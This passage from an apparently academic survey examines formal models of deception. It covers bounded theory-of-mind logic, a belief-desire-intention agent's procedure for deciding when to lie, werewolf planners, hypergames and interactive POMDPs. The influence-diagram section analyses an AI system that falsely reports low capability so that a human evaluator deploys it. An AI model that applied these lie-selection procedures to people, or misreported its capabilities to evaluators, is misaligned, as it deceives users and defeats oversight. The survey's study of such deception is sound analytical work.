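Most logics of this kind allow agents to reason about each other's beliefs to any depth. In the 2026 logic, Top, Verbrugge and de Weerd label each belief with the theory-of-mind order at which the agent is reasoning. An agent reasoning at order m can attribute order m to itself but at most order m − 1 to anyone else. Depth therefore counts changes of perspective. "I believe that I believe p" involves none, while "I believe that you believe that I believe p" involves two. The researchers base this distinction on experiments in which people were slower and made more errors when reasoning about someone else's beliefs than about their own. They also set a maximum order for all agents, and suggest that 42 would be more than enough for any human interaction.

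An agent reasoning at order zero cannot represent anyone else's beliefs. In the diagram, other agents have no possible states from its point of view, so it treats them as believing everything. Top and colleagues call such an agent confused. They acknowledge that studies of children suggest that someone who cannot take another person's perspective instead answers from their own.

An agent that follows these rules always assumes that others reason less deeply than it does. If two agents both reason at order one, each thinks the other reasons at order zero, and neither considers it possible that both are at order one. This could be a problem for a deceiver in the two-room game, where misjudging the target's depth by one step leads it to send the wrong message.

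A limit on depth also affects who can be deceived. In the paper's example, agent a knows that p is true and reasons at order one, while agent b does not know whether p is true and reasons at order zero. Agent a lies, "I don't believe p." Understanding this requires taking a's perspective, which b cannot do. Top and colleagues assume that b ignores the statement, so the lie fails. The same happens if a says "I believe p is false." A plain "p is false" requires no change of perspective, so it could still fool b.

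Shallow targets may be immune to lies about what the speaker believes, such as the crime boss's lie to his henchman, but this depends on what agents do with statements they cannot follow. Top and colleagues also describe an alternative rule, from work by Minculescu, in which an agent drops the belief operators that are too deep for it. Under that rule, b would interpret "I believe p is false" as "p is false", and the lie would succeed. Some evidence favours this alternative, since children who fail at second-order reasoning tend to fall back on first-order reasoning rather than guess.

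Proofs and worked examples support the logic. The proofs show that its rules never lead from true premises to a false conclusion, and that they can derive everything that follows from a set of premises. The researchers ran no experiment. They had fitted an earlier version to data from people playing a card puzzle called Aces and Eights, but that version covered only truthful announcements. The new logic describes how a lie changes beliefs, but it has no operator for intention and so does not represent the speaker's reason for lying.

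### Agents that simulate the target

Sarkadi and colleagues gave their deceiver, Donald, a goal and a procedure for choosing lies. Donald and Ivan are belief-desire-intention agents, programs that store what they take to be true and what they want, and choose actions accordingly. In one example, Donald sells cars and wants Ivan to conclude that he should buy a BMW, which Donald believes is unsafe. Donald knows that Ivan considers any safe car worth buying. When Ivan asks whether the BMW is safe, Donald proceeds as follows:

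1. It imagines answering "not safe", adds this to its model of Ivan's beliefs, and finds that Ivan would not decide to buy.
2. It imagines answering "safe", and finds that Ivan would.
3. It estimates its chance of success by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1: Ivan's trust in Donald, Donald's skill at reading that trust, and Donald's confidence in its model of Ivan.
4. If the product is high enough, it lies. Otherwise it tells the truth.

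A reckless Donald requires a product of at least 0.25 and a cautious one at least 0.75. With all three numbers at 0.8, the product is 0.51, so a reckless Donald lies. Ivan is sceptical but trusts Donald just enough to believe the answer, and decides to buy. A cautious Donald would be honest even if all three numbers were 0.9, because their product is only 0.73.

In steps 1 and 2, Donald assumes that Ivan will believe whatever Donald says. Ivan's trust affects only the estimate in step 3. This leads to a strange result when trust is 0.4 and the other two numbers are 0.8. The product is 0.26, so a cautious Donald gives up on deceiving Ivan and truthfully answers "not safe". A sceptical Ivan distrusts the answer, believes the opposite, and decides to buy the car.

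Sarkadi and colleagues call this "unintended deception", although their own definition of deception requires an intention to deceive. Carson would say that Donald had only misled Ivan. If Donald had predicted Ivan's reaction, it could have told the truth as a double bluff. Sarkadi and colleagues left this out because it would need a higher-order theory of mind than their agents have.

The result also depends on a crude form of scepticism. Ivan must believe either the answer or its opposite, whereas a more sensible sceptic could remain undecided. Ivan also doesn't consider what Donald stands to gain. A buyer who distrusts car dealers still has good reason to believe one who says that his own car is unsafe.

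Sarkadi and colleagues implemented the model in Jason, a programming language for agents. To evaluate it, they listed the outcomes for each combination of a reckless or cautious Donald with a credulous or sceptical Ivan. These outcomes show what follows from the rules, but not how well the procedure would work against people or other programs. The designer also has to supply the trust, skill and confidence values, because the model has no method for estimating them.

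### A planner with stored models of others

Donald's model of Ivan has a single layer, while the planner that Dias and colleagues describe in *The Great Deceivers* can have any number of layers. Each agent keeps a database of its own beliefs and a simplified copy of itself to model each other agent. Each copy contains further copies, down to the chosen number of levels.

A list of names separated by colons identifies the copy that holds a belief. In an agent's memory, A:B:Suspects(C) means "I think that A thinks that B suspects C." Reversing the names to B:A:Suspects(C) changes the meaning to "I think that B thinks that A suspects C."

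An agent keeps the copies up to date by tracking who can see what. Suppose A sees an event and knows that B and C saw it too, but knows that B cannot see C. A then records the event in its models of B and C, but not in its model of B's model of C. Maxi's test requires the same kind of tracking, with fewer layers.

The planner can also use the notation to set goals. Suppose Rob is the werewolf, and Ann and Tom are two of his potential victims. The goal Ann:Suspects(Tom) is to make Ann suspect Tom, and the goal Ann:Rob:Suspects(Tom) is to make her believe that Rob suspects Tom. Rob can work out what Ann will infer, because his model of her uses the same inference rules as he does. But the models do not include planning, so he cannot predict her schemes.

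*Lie to Me* (Dias, Reis and Paiva, 2013) compared a one-level werewolf with a two-level one in simulated games against four victims. Each round, every player accuses someone, and the group then excludes one player. The werewolf wins if it survives until only one victim is left. The one-level werewolf tried to eliminate victims who suspected it and to direct suspicion towards victims nobody had accused yet. The two-level werewolf tried to avoid attention by making the victims believe it thought as they did.

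Each version played ten games. The one-level werewolf lost all ten, while the two-level werewolf won two and lasted 0.6 turns longer on average. Dias and colleagues take this as a sign that a second level helps.

Ten games with each version are far too few to establish that. If the two versions were equally good and two of the twenty games were wins, the chance that the two-level version would have both wins is 10/20 × 9/19, or about 24%. Even a werewolf that wins one game in five will lose ten in a row about 11% of the time.

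More games could show whether the two-level werewolf was better, but not whether its extra level was the reason, because the two werewolves also followed different strategies. A one-level werewolf could also try to avoid suspicion by accusing whomever most victims suspect, since it already models their suspicions. A fairer test would give both werewolves the goal of avoiding suspicion and vary only the number of levels each can use.

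### Hypergames

In the two-room game, both players know the rules, and the deceiver can mislead the target only about the room. Outside such examples, people and programs can also be wrong about what game they are playing. In 1977, Peter Bennett introduced the hypergame, a collection of games, one for each player. Each game contains the players, moves and preferences as that player sees them.

Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, give the example of rock-paper-scissors with a player who does not realise that scissors is allowed. Call the player who knows all the rules Olga and the other one Pete. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Extending the example shows how the levels of a hypergame differ:

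| Level | What the players know | What they play | Olga's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Pete has never heard of scissors. Neither player realises that they see different games. | Pete plays paper, which cannot lose to rock or paper. Olga plays at random. | 0 |
| Second | Olga also knows that Pete has never heard of scissors. | Pete plays paper, Olga plays scissors. | 1 |
| Third | Pete has found out about scissors, and knows that Olga thinks he hasn't. | Olga plays scissors, Pete plays rock. | −1 |

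To exploit Pete's ignorance, Olga must know about it. This requires a belief about what he believes, which is first-order theory of mind. Representing this takes at least a second-level hypergame, so a hypergame's level is one higher than the order of theory of mind it needs. At the third level, Pete exploits Olga's false belief about his own beliefs. If he helped maintain that belief, for example by playing only rock and paper in practice rounds, he is a second-order deceiver.

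A player in a hypergame deceives another by shaping the other's picture of the game. Trencsenyi and colleagues distinguish pictures that omit something real from pictures that include something unreal. Olga could try to cause the first error by hiding the rule about scissors. Network defenders cause the second with honeypots, fake computers that attackers mistake for real ones. Cybersecurity is the most common application among the 49 studies analysed in detail in the survey.

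However, a hypergame does not represent how a player came to hold a false belief. The hypergame is the same whether Pete failed to read the rules or Olga told him that scissors was not allowed, and only the second is deception. To apply Carson's definition, an analyst would also have to know how Pete's belief arose and what Olga intended.

Bennett's hypergames rank outcomes without assigning numbers to them. A later version by Vane and Lehner adds probabilities. In the survey's rock-paper-scissors example, a player sees a 50% chance that the opponent cannot play scissors and chooses evenly between rock and paper. The player splits the other 50% equally between random play and the typical choices of online players, which are nearly random. The player therefore expects rock 41% of the time, paper 42% and scissors 17%. The best move is paper, which earns 0.25 on average.

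This calculation is risky if the opponent has planted the idea that it cannot play scissors. Vane therefore adds a number g, the "fear of being outguessed", and values a plan at 1 − g times its expected payoff plus g times its worst payoff. Paper's worst payoff is −1, so its value is 0.25(1 − g) − g, which is negative once g exceeds 0.2. The player then does better to play at random, which earns 0 on average against any opponent.

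### Replacing equilibrium with recursive best response

The usual extension of Nash equilibrium to hypergames requires the players' strategies to form an equilibrium in every player's own game. Olga and Pete have no such strategies at the first level, because the only equilibrium in Olga's game is for both to play at random, while in Pete's it is for both to play paper. The theory therefore makes no prediction, even though each player has a good reason for what they do.

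*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) addresses a similar problem using multi-agent influence diagrams, which are graphs like the one for the war game. Each agent has its own diagram of the situation and beliefs about the other agents' diagrams.

In their example, an AI system has high capability with probability 0.1 and low capability with probability 0.9. It reports one or the other, and a human decides whether to deploy it. The AI gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 otherwise. The human is testing for honesty and can see the AI's true capability, but the AI thinks that the human is testing for dangerous capabilities and sees only the report. The human's payoffs in the two diagrams are:

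| Human's decision | In reality | In the AI's diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Do not deploy | 0 | 0 |
| Deploy | 1 if the report was true, −5 if it was false | 1 if capability is low, −5 if it is high |

Here the AI and the human cannot have started with the same probabilities for every possible situation, although game theorists usually assume that all players did and that they differ only in what they have learned since. The AI would be certain of its own diagram whichever diagram was correct, so any shared starting probabilities would have to assign zero to the real situation, and the human could never have come to believe in it.

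Foxabbott and colleagues prove that Nash equilibria still exist in such games under mild conditions, but argue that some of them are unreasonable. The human's policy has to cover both diagrams. The human is certain that the AI's diagram is wrong, so the policy's actions there don't affect the human's expected payoff, and an equilibrium can have the human act at random in that diagram. But the AI believes that its diagram is correct and that the human knows this. If the AI always reports low capability, deploying it in that diagram gives the human an average payoff of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, while not deploying it gives 0. The AI therefore has no reason to expect a rational human to act at random.

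Recursive best response avoids this by giving the agents a limited depth and working upwards from the deepest belief:

1. Assume that the AI thinks the human expects honest reports.
2. In the AI's diagram, a human who expects honest reports deploys the AI only if it reports low capability.
3. The AI's best response is always to report low capability. It expects the human to deploy it every time.
4. The human works all this out, sees the AI's true capability, and deploys it only if the report is true.

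The human deploys the AI when its capability is low and rejects it when its capability is high, so the AI's average payoff is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the AI always told the truth, the human would always deploy it, and its payoff would be 1. The AI's lie doesn't deceive the human. It is the AI that has a false belief, about the purpose of the test. The human has deceived the AI only if the human intentionally caused or maintained that belief, and the diagrams don't show whether this happened.

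In this solution, every agent responds sensibly to its beliefs about the others, which need not be correct. However, the answer depends on the assumption in step 1. If the AI had thought that the human expected reversed reports, the human in step 2 would deploy it only after a report of high capability, and the AI would always report high. The method works best when there is independent evidence of where an agent's reasoning stops.

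### Degrees of belief, learning and cost

All five formalisms can represent a belief about a belief, but they simplify different parts of the problem:

| Formalism | Degrees of belief | Learning | Cost of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic of Top and colleagues | None. | Announcements change beliefs, but not the order at which an agent can reason. | Not analysed. Each lie like the one in their example doubles the number of states. |
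| Donald and Ivan | Numbers for trust, skill and confidence, but beliefs are all or nothing. | None about trust, which is a fixed input. | Low, with one simulation for each possible answer, but only one layer of beliefs. |
| N-level planner | None. | Agents record what they observe, but always assume that others reason as they do. | With five players, each agent stores 20 models for two levels and 84 for three. |
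| Hypergames | None in Bennett's version. Vane and Lehner's has probabilities. | None in the basic theory. Some later versions update the players' pictures. | With five players, a third-level hypergame can contain 125 games. |
| Influence diagrams of Foxabbott and colleagues | Probabilities for events and for diagrams. | Agents take account of what they observe during a game. | Not analysed. The method has to solve the diagrams at every depth. |

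A deceiver without degrees of belief cannot compare tricks by how likely they are to work. In the two-room game, a lie worked with probability 0.7 against the target of unknown depth. The logic can represent only that all three types of target are possible, so the deceiver knows that either message might work but not which is better. With an influence diagram, which can include the probabilities, the deceiver can work out that the lie is the better choice.

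Learning matters when the deceiver meets the same target again. If the target searches the room named in the message, it isn't the type that expects a lie. The probability that it trusts the message then rises from 0.5 to 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, and the probability that it expects a double bluff rises from 0.2 to about 0.29. Donald can't revise its estimate this way. If a lie failed and Ivan asked the same question again, Donald would use the same estimate of Ivan's trust and give the same answer.

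## Deceivers that model others with probabilities

Unlike Donald, an agent that assigns a probability to everything it is unsure of, including what others believe, can revise its estimates after every move. The best-known model of such agents is the interactive POMDP. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) develops it from an older model of a single agent in an uncertain world.

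### Hidden states and Bayesian updating

The older model, the POMDP or partially observable Markov decision process, describes an agent that cannot see the true state of its surroundings. Each action earns a reward, may change the state, and gives the agent an observation that is only partly reliable. The agent's belief b assigns a probability to every possible state. After an action and an observation o, the agent revises its belief by Bayes' rule:

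new b(s) ∝ P(o | s) × Σ_s′ P(s | s′) b(s′)

The sum gives the probability that the action led to state s, across all possible earlier states s′. The factor P(o | s) then gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely. The sign ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to 1.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with the tiger game. A contestant faces two doors, one hiding a prize worth 10 and the other a tiger, which carries a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1, and the growl seems to come from the tiger's door 85% of the time. The contestant starts at even odds, so after one growl from the left, the probability that the tiger is behind the left door is 0.85. Opening the right door would then earn 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average, so it is better to listen again. A second growl from the left raises the probability to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²),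 or about 0.97, and opening the right door would now earn about 6.7 on average.

Suppose somebody else in the studio can also open doors. In a POMDP, the contestant can represent this person only as noise, for example as a chance of 0.1 per turn that each door opens by itself. Growls then become less useful, because the situation may change between them. The noise is fixed, so the contestant never learns what the other person tends to do. The contestant also can't plan to deceive anyone, because its model contains nobody with beliefs.

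### Putting the other agent into the state

The interactive POMDP adds a model of the other agent to the hidden state. Each combination of a world state and a model is called an interactive state, and the agent keeps a probability for each one. The simplest models describe only a habit, such as choosing all actions equally often. Richer models describe the other agent's type, which here includes its beliefs, preferences, senses and available actions. Those beliefs may be about interactive states too, so they can include a model of the first agent, and so on.

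When the agent sees the other agent act, it raises the probability of the types that were likely to act that way. It also works out what each type must now believe, given what it will have seen.

No agent can read or change another's beliefs directly. *Active Deception using Factored Interactive POMDPs to Recognize Cyber Attacker's Intent* (2020) explains that an agent's actions affect only the physical state, and the other agent updates its beliefs when it observes something. This builds Mahon's view of deception into the model. A deceiver can plant evidence, but it cannot do the equivalent of operating on Ben's brain or writing a sentence into a Smallville inhabitant's memory file.

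With unlimited nesting of beliefs, agents can in general compute only approximate plans. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore also define a finite version, which starts from an agent with no beliefs about others' beliefs and adds levels from there. Each agent chooses the best response to what it expects the other to do, as in recursive best response. Because those expectations can be wrong, the solutions need not be equilibria.

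### From DoM(−1) to DoM(k)

The February 2026 version of *ℵ-IPOMDP* numbers the levels by depth of mentalising, or DoM. It calls an agent's fixed traits, such as its preferences, its persona, written ψ. An agent's type is its persona together with its beliefs. If h is the history of moves so far, the levels are:

1. A DoM(−1) agent has no model of others. Its policy π(a | ψ, last move) depends only on its persona and the other agent's last move.
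2. A DoM(0) agent assumes that the other agent is DoM(−1), and infers its persona from its moves: p(ψ | h) ∝ P(last move | ψ) × p(ψ | earlier moves).
3. A DoM(1) agent assumes that the other agent is DoM(0). It keeps a probability p(ψ, b | h) for each combination of a persona ψ and a belief b. Because it knows how a DoM(0) agent updates, it can predict how b will change after each of its own moves.
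4. A DoM(k) agent assumes that the other agent is DoM(k−1), with beliefs about a DoM(k−2) version of the first agent, and so on down.

The agents choose actions with a softmax rule, P(a) ∝ exp(Q(a)/τ), where Q(a) is the total reward the agent expects from action a. The temperature τ determines how random the choice is. At a low temperature the agent nearly always takes the best action, but every action still has some probability. This randomness helps deceivers, because a target can attribute a surprising move to chance.

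A DoM(k) agent assumes the other agent is DoM(k−1), and never considers that the other might be shallower than that or as deep as itself. Alon's *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* mentions the cognitive hierarchy, a broader model, as an alternative to these strict levels, but notes that it still takes a lot of computation.

### Planning through the target's beliefs

To evaluate a possible move, a DoM(k) agent simulates what would follow:

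1. It imagines making the move.
2. It updates the simulated target's belief, using the rule that a DoM(k−1) agent would use.
3. It works out what the target would then do.
4. It adds its immediate reward to what it expects to earn later, so that V = E[u + γ V_next]. Here u is the immediate reward and γ is a discount on later rewards.

A move can therefore be worth making even if it lowers the agent's immediate reward. *ℵ-IPOMDP* expresses the delayed effect as the product of three factors: how much the agent's policy changes the target's belief, how much that belief changes the target's policy, and how much the target's policy changes the agent's reward. If any factor is zero, the agent gains nothing by trying to influence the target's beliefs. For example, the second factor is zero when the target is a seller with fixed prices, because its beliefs about a buyer don't affect what it charges.

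Aitchison and colleagues had to give their red soldier a bonus for misleading onlookers. Here the agents maximise only their ordinary rewards, and they deceive others when false beliefs in those others would raise these rewards. In a cooperative game, the same planning would usually lead an agent to share what it knows.

The number of single-agent problems an agent has to solve grows exponentially with its DoM level. If it considers |M| possible models of the other agent, it has to solve |M|^k problems at DoM(k). With ten models, that is 10 problems at DoM(1) and 1,000 at DoM(3). *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) limits the computation by following a random sample of the possible beliefs at each level. Sampling alone does not reduce the number of plans the agent has to compare. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages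 of Thought* (2026) points out that using such a general model for every situation makes many simple situations needlessly hard to solve.

### Four conditions for deception

*ℵ-IPOMDP* uses this machinery to state four necessary conditions for a policy π† to be deceptive:

1. The deception pays. V(π†) ≥ V(π) for every other policy π, where V is the total reward the deceiver expects.
2. The target has a false belief. For some part of the game, P(θ* | h) ≥ P(θ† | h), where P is the target's probability, θ† is the deceiver's true type and θ* is a false one.
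3. The false belief costs the target something. The regret R = E[u | π_false] − E[u | π_k+1] is negative. The first term is the reward the target expects when it acts on its false belief. The second is what it would expect if it could reason one level deeper than the DoM(k) deceiver.
4. The deceiver reasons more deeply, so DoM(deceiver) > DoM(target).

The target cannot calculate R because it cannot reason at the required depth. The paper therefore estimates R as r − E(r), the reward the target received minus the reward it expected given its false belief.

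The second condition also has a version for nested beliefs. Let p† be what the deceiver really believes about the target's persona, and p* something it does not believe. The target has a false nested belief if

P(p* | h) ≥ P(p† | h)

where P is again the target's probability. The crime boss who lies to a suspected informant is an example. He really believes that the henchman is disloyal (p†). If the henchman gives a probability of 0.7 to the boss thinking him loyal (p*) and 0.3 to the boss thinking him disloyal, the condition holds. The trick needs a target of at least DoM(1), and so, by the fourth condition, a deceiver of at least DoM(2).

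### A greedy sender that poses as a random one

The paper's main example is an ultimatum game with 12 rounds. In each round, a sender gets 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as offered; otherwise, neither gets anything.

DoM(−1) senders come in three types. One makes random offers. The other two have thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, and value an accepted offer at 1 − offer − threshold, so they can offer up to 0.9 and 0.5 respectively without a loss. They start low. If the receiver rejects an offer, they make a higher one, and once it accepts one, they never offer more than that amount.

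A DoM(0) receiver can usually tell a threshold sender from a random one after a few offers. It rejects a threshold sender's offers until the sender stops improving them. It accepts any offer from a random sender, because rejecting one doesn't affect the next.

A DoM(1) sender with a threshold can predict all of this. It would like the receiver to accept low offers, so it poses as a random sender, which it does by starting with a generous offer. Suppose that the receiver begins by thinking the three types equally likely, and the sender offers half. A random sender makes this offer with probability 1/11. For either threshold sender, the softmax rule with a temperature of 0.1 gives a probability of about 0.01. The receiver's new belief is

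P(random | offer) = (⅓ × 1/11) / (⅓ × 1/11 + ⅔ × 0.01) ≈ 0.82

The sender then lowers its offers sharply. *ℵ-IPOMDP* explains that this doesn't reveal the sender's type because a random sender is equally likely to make any offer. That explanation is incomplete, because Bayes' rule also takes into account how likely a threshold sender is to make the same offer. Once the receiver has accepted half, a threshold sender has a probability of about 0.64 of offering 0.1 next. A single offer of 0.1 would reduce the probability of "random" from 82% to about 39%. How long the disguise lasts depends on how unusual the first offer was and on what the sender does later. Offering more than the receiver has already accepted would restore the disguise completely, because a threshold sender never does this.

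In the simulations, the disguise lasted for all 12 rounds. The receiver kept assigning a higher probability to a random sender than to a threshold sender, so it expected an average offer of about half. The DoM(1) sender kept 40% more than the receiver expected when its threshold was 0.1, and 70% more when its threshold was 0.5.

The paper also simulates a game in which the deceiver can meet a target that sees through it. Chance selects one of two games, and the players repeat it for 12 rounds without seeing their payoffs until the end. The row player may know which game it is, but the column player doesn't. The row player's payoffs are as follows, and the column player loses whatever the row player wins:

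| Game and row | Left column | Middle column | Right column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game 2, top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A DoM(−1) row player assumes the column player chooses at random. If it knows it is in game 1, it plays top, which earns 2 on average compared with 2/3 for bottom. In game 2 it plays bottom. A DoM(0) column player can therefore infer the game from the row player's move, and chooses the column in which it loses nothing.

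A DoM(1) row player in game 1 plays bottom, as though it were in game 2. The DoM(0) column player chooses left and loses 4. With this trick, the two players' rewards differed by an average of 7 points.

A DoM(2) column player expects the trick, so it takes bottom as a sign of game 1, chooses the right column and wins 2. The DoM(1) row player cannot represent an opponent that recognizes the trick. It still believes that the column player believes they are in game 2, and attributes the choice of column to softmax randomness.

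### Buyers who feign interest and sellers who stop listening

Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, used the same kind of agents to study a buyer who hides what it likes. The game has three stages:

1. A buyer walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it. Its reward is the fruit's value to it minus the distance walked.
2. A seller sees which fruit the buyer chose and how far away both were, but not how much the buyer values them. It sets a price for each.
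3. The buyer buys one more fruit. Its reward is the value minus the price, and the seller earns the price.

The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the distances and the prices. Apart from softmax randomness, a DoM(−1) buyer therefore takes the apple exactly when its value exceeds its distance. If the buyer walks 8 steps for an apple, a DoM(0) seller infers that the buyer values it at 8 or more, and charges just under 8.

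A simplified case without the randomness shows why a DoM(1) buyer distorts this signal. Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange is 9, and the buyer values the apple at 0.5 and the orange at 9.5. The seller initially treats all values as equally likely. It then prices the fruit the buyer chose to maximise the price times the chance of a sale.

| | Buyer first takes the orange | Buyer first takes the apple |
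|---|---|---|
| Reward from the first fruit | 9.5 − 9 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 |
| What a DoM(0) seller infers | The orange is worth at least 9 | The apple is worth at least 1 |
| Price of the orange | 9 | 5 |
| Reward from then buying the orange | 9.5 − 9 = 0.5 | 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 |
| Total | 1 | 4 |

By eating a fruit it doesn't like, the buyer loses 1 in the first stage and gains 4 in the third. A DoM(1) buyer always takes a fruit this close, whatever its preferences.

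Alon and colleagues measure the distortion with mutual information, which is the amount the buyer's choice reveals about its preferences:

I(r; a) = H(a) − H(a | r)

H(a) is an observer's uncertainty about the choice a, in bits, and H(a | r) is the uncertainty left once the observer knows the preferences r. In the simplified game, a DoM(−1) buyer's preferences fully determine its choice, so H(a | r) is 0. If both fruits are 5 steps away, the buyer takes each fruit half the time, and its choice reveals 1 bit. If the apple is 1 step away, the buyer takes it 90% of the time, and its choice reveals 0.47 bits on average. A DoM(1) buyer always takes the near apple, so its choice reveals nothing.

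Mutual information measures how well the buyer hides its preferences, not how badly it misleads the seller. A seller who knows that the buyer always takes the near fruit can't infer its preferences from that choice, but hasn't been misled. The researchers also measured the difference between the policy the seller attributes to the buyer and the buyer's actual policy. This difference was large when a DoM(0) seller faced a DoM(1) buyer, and much smaller when a DoM(2) seller faced a DoM(3) buyer.

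For the seller, they measure how far the buyer's choice moves its belief, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the beliefs before and after. A low value indicates scepticism. The full simulations, with softmax randomness, gave these results:

| Agent | What it does | What happens to the information |
|---|---|---|
| DoM(−1) buyer | Takes the fruit that is worth more after subtracting the walk. | Its choice reveals most when the fruits are about equally far away. |
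| DoM(0) seller | Treats every choice as honest. | Its belief moves after every choice. |
| DoM(1) buyer | Takes a very near fruit whatever its preferences. Is as likely as not to take an apple 7 steps away only if it values the apple at about 7.5. | Its choice reveals much less, especially when one fruit is close. |
| DoM(2) seller | Ignores the choice of a very near fruit, and treats the choice of the farther fruit as strong evidence. | Its belief moves little or not at all when the buyer takes the nearer fruit. |
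| DoM(3) buyer | Acts much like a DoM(1) buyer, with small tricks when the fruits are about equally far away. | Its choice reveals slightly less than a DoM(1) buyer's in some settings, and more in others. |

The DoM(1) buyer also tricks the seller by being reluctant to take the apple at 7 steps. When it leaves the apple, the seller concludes that the apple is worth less than 7 to the buyer and charges too little.

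A sceptical seller avoids the mistake but still does not recover the information. In the simplified case, a DoM(2) seller learns nothing from seeing the buyer take the near apple, so it charges 5 for each fruit, the same as the fooled DoM(0) seller.

### Testing the conditions

This case is a problem for the third condition. The seller falsely believes that the apple is worth at least 1 to the buyer, and it sells the orange for 5 when an honest first choice would have let it charge 9. But the condition compares the seller with one that reasons a level deeper than the buyer, and that seller also earns 5, so R is zero. The estimate r − E(r) is also zero, because the seller earned the 5 it expected. Yet *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of *ℵ-IPOMDP*, gives feigned interest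 of this kind as an example of deception. Comparing the target with one that knew the facts would fix the problem, since such a seller would have charged about 9.5.

The second condition is too easy to meet if we apply it to whole types. A DoM(0) receiver's model contains no DoM(1) senders, so it assigns zero probability to a DoM(1) sender's true type, however honest the sender is. *ℵ-IPOMDP* acknowledges that the target will always be wrong about a deeper agent's type, and therefore also states the condition for the persona alone. That version is the useful one because an honest deeper agent can reveal its persona. Because the condition uses ≥, it also allows ties, so a target that thinks a true and a false persona equally likely meets it, although the target is only ignorant, not deceived.

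The formula also leaves out causation. The paper describes a deceptive policy as one that "installs" false beliefs, but the inequality requires only that the target has one. When the DoM(2) column player beats the DoM(1) row player, all four formulas can hold, because the column player gains from its choice of column, the row player loses points through a false nested belief, and the column player reasons more deeply. But the column player did nothing to create or protect that belief. Its choice of the right column was evidence against the belief, which the row player explained away. The column player benefits from the mistake as Murat does if he waits for Ayla to leave and takes the chocolate. To capture Carson's third condition, the formula would have to compare what the target believes with what it would have believed under another policy.

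The first condition excludes deceivers that plan badly. In the two-room game with a target of unknown depth, for example, a deceiver that tries a double bluff has chosen the worse policy. If the target happens to expect a lie, it goes to the wrong room, but the condition does not count this as deception. It seems better to require that the deceiver expects to gain, rather than that it has found the best available policy.

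The fourth condition is the most doubtful, because it rules out deception between equals. *ℵ-IPOMDP* calls poker a canonical example of deception in zero-sum games, and a poker player can bluff an opponent who reasons just as deeply but can't see the cards. In Ward and colleagues' war game, the bluff works even though the target knows that weak signallers defend. The simulations don't test the condition, because they never pair agents of equal depth. Senders, buyers and row players are always DoM(−1), DoM(1) or DoM(3), and their opponents are DoM(0) or DoM(2).

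*ℵ-IPOMDP* concludes that deception requires theory of mind, and the experiment in *Belief Without Behavior* assumes the same. This contradicts the definitions by Kenton and colleagues and by Park and colleagues, which don't require theory of mind. It also conflicts with the 2024 version of *ℵ-IPOMDP*, which recognises "black-box" deception, where the deceiver learns from experience how a target responds to each input and exploits the pattern without modelling the target's reasoning. In their work on buyers and sellers, Alon and colleagues cite examples of this from AI. A Go program learned ruses by playing against itself, and CICERO learned to withhold information, both without an explicit model of the opponent.

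The argument for requiring a deceiver to be deeper than its target is that deception fails if the target notices it, and a shallower target can't recognise a deeper agent's plan. But a target can also fail to notice because it lacks information or doesn't adapt. The appendix to *ℵ-IPOMDP* describes a trickster who puts a coin attached to a rod into a vending machine, and pulls it out once the machine has released a can. The trick works because the machine doesn't compare the coins it holds with the cans it has sold. A target that discovers the trick a round later was still deceived in the earlier round. Greater depth helps explain why some deceptions go undetected, but that doesn't make it part of the definition of deception.

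The paper also applies its definition to an agent that has no beliefs about others. When a DoM(0) receiver rejects low offers to make a DoM(−1) threshold sender raise them, *ℵ-IPOMDP* calls this deceptive, and puts both the sender's "false-beliefs" and its "mind" in quotation marks. The sender has no probabilities for the receiver's type, so the second condition cannot apply. It stores only the lowest and highest offers worth making. One could treat the lower limit as a belief that the receiver will refuse anything less, which is false if the receiver would accept a lower offer in the last round. On the dispositional view, that may be enough for a false belief about the world. But then the receiver doesn't need the theory of mind that the fourth condition appeals to, only knowledge of how the sender reacts to a rejection. Unless we count the sender's limits as beliefs, the receiver is bargaining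 hard with a simple program, not deceiving it.

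## When a higher order pays, and what a lower-order target can do

The deceivers in the DoM simulations always reasoned exactly one level deeper than their targets, and they outperformed them. This doesn't show that agents should reason as deeply as they can. Reasoning at a further order might add very little, and it might do harm if the other agent is simpler than expected.

### What each order adds

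In their rock-paper-scissors simulations, de Weerd and colleagues paired each agent with an opponent whose theory of mind was one order lower. A match lasted 20 games, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, and the researchers averaged the scores over 1,000 matches. They also varied the agents' learning speed, which determines how much weight an agent gives the latest move compared with earlier ones.

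First-order agents beat zero-order agents at any learning speed above 0.1, and under the best conditions averaged 0.9 points per game. Second-order agents did about as well against first-order agents. Third-order agents could still beat second-order agents, but never averaged as much as 0.3 points. When a fourth-order agent met a third-order one, the faster learner usually won.

The drop after the second order is more likely to come from opponents changing how they reason than from the game having only three moves. A third-order agent's deepest model assumes an opponent that always reasons at the second order, but the actual opponent switches between orders as its confidence in them rises and falls. With only three moves, deeper reasoning can lead back to a move that shallower reasoning would also have chosen. For example, when both players have mostly been playing rock, a third-order player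 picks paper, as a zero-order player would. But third-order agents gained about as little in a version with five moves, each of which loses to exactly one other. Matches of 50 or 100 games showed the same pattern.

Theory of mind helped much less in a version where every move loses to two others. The first-order agent's best score fell from 0.9 to 0.3, perhaps because an opponent with two equally good replies is harder to predict.

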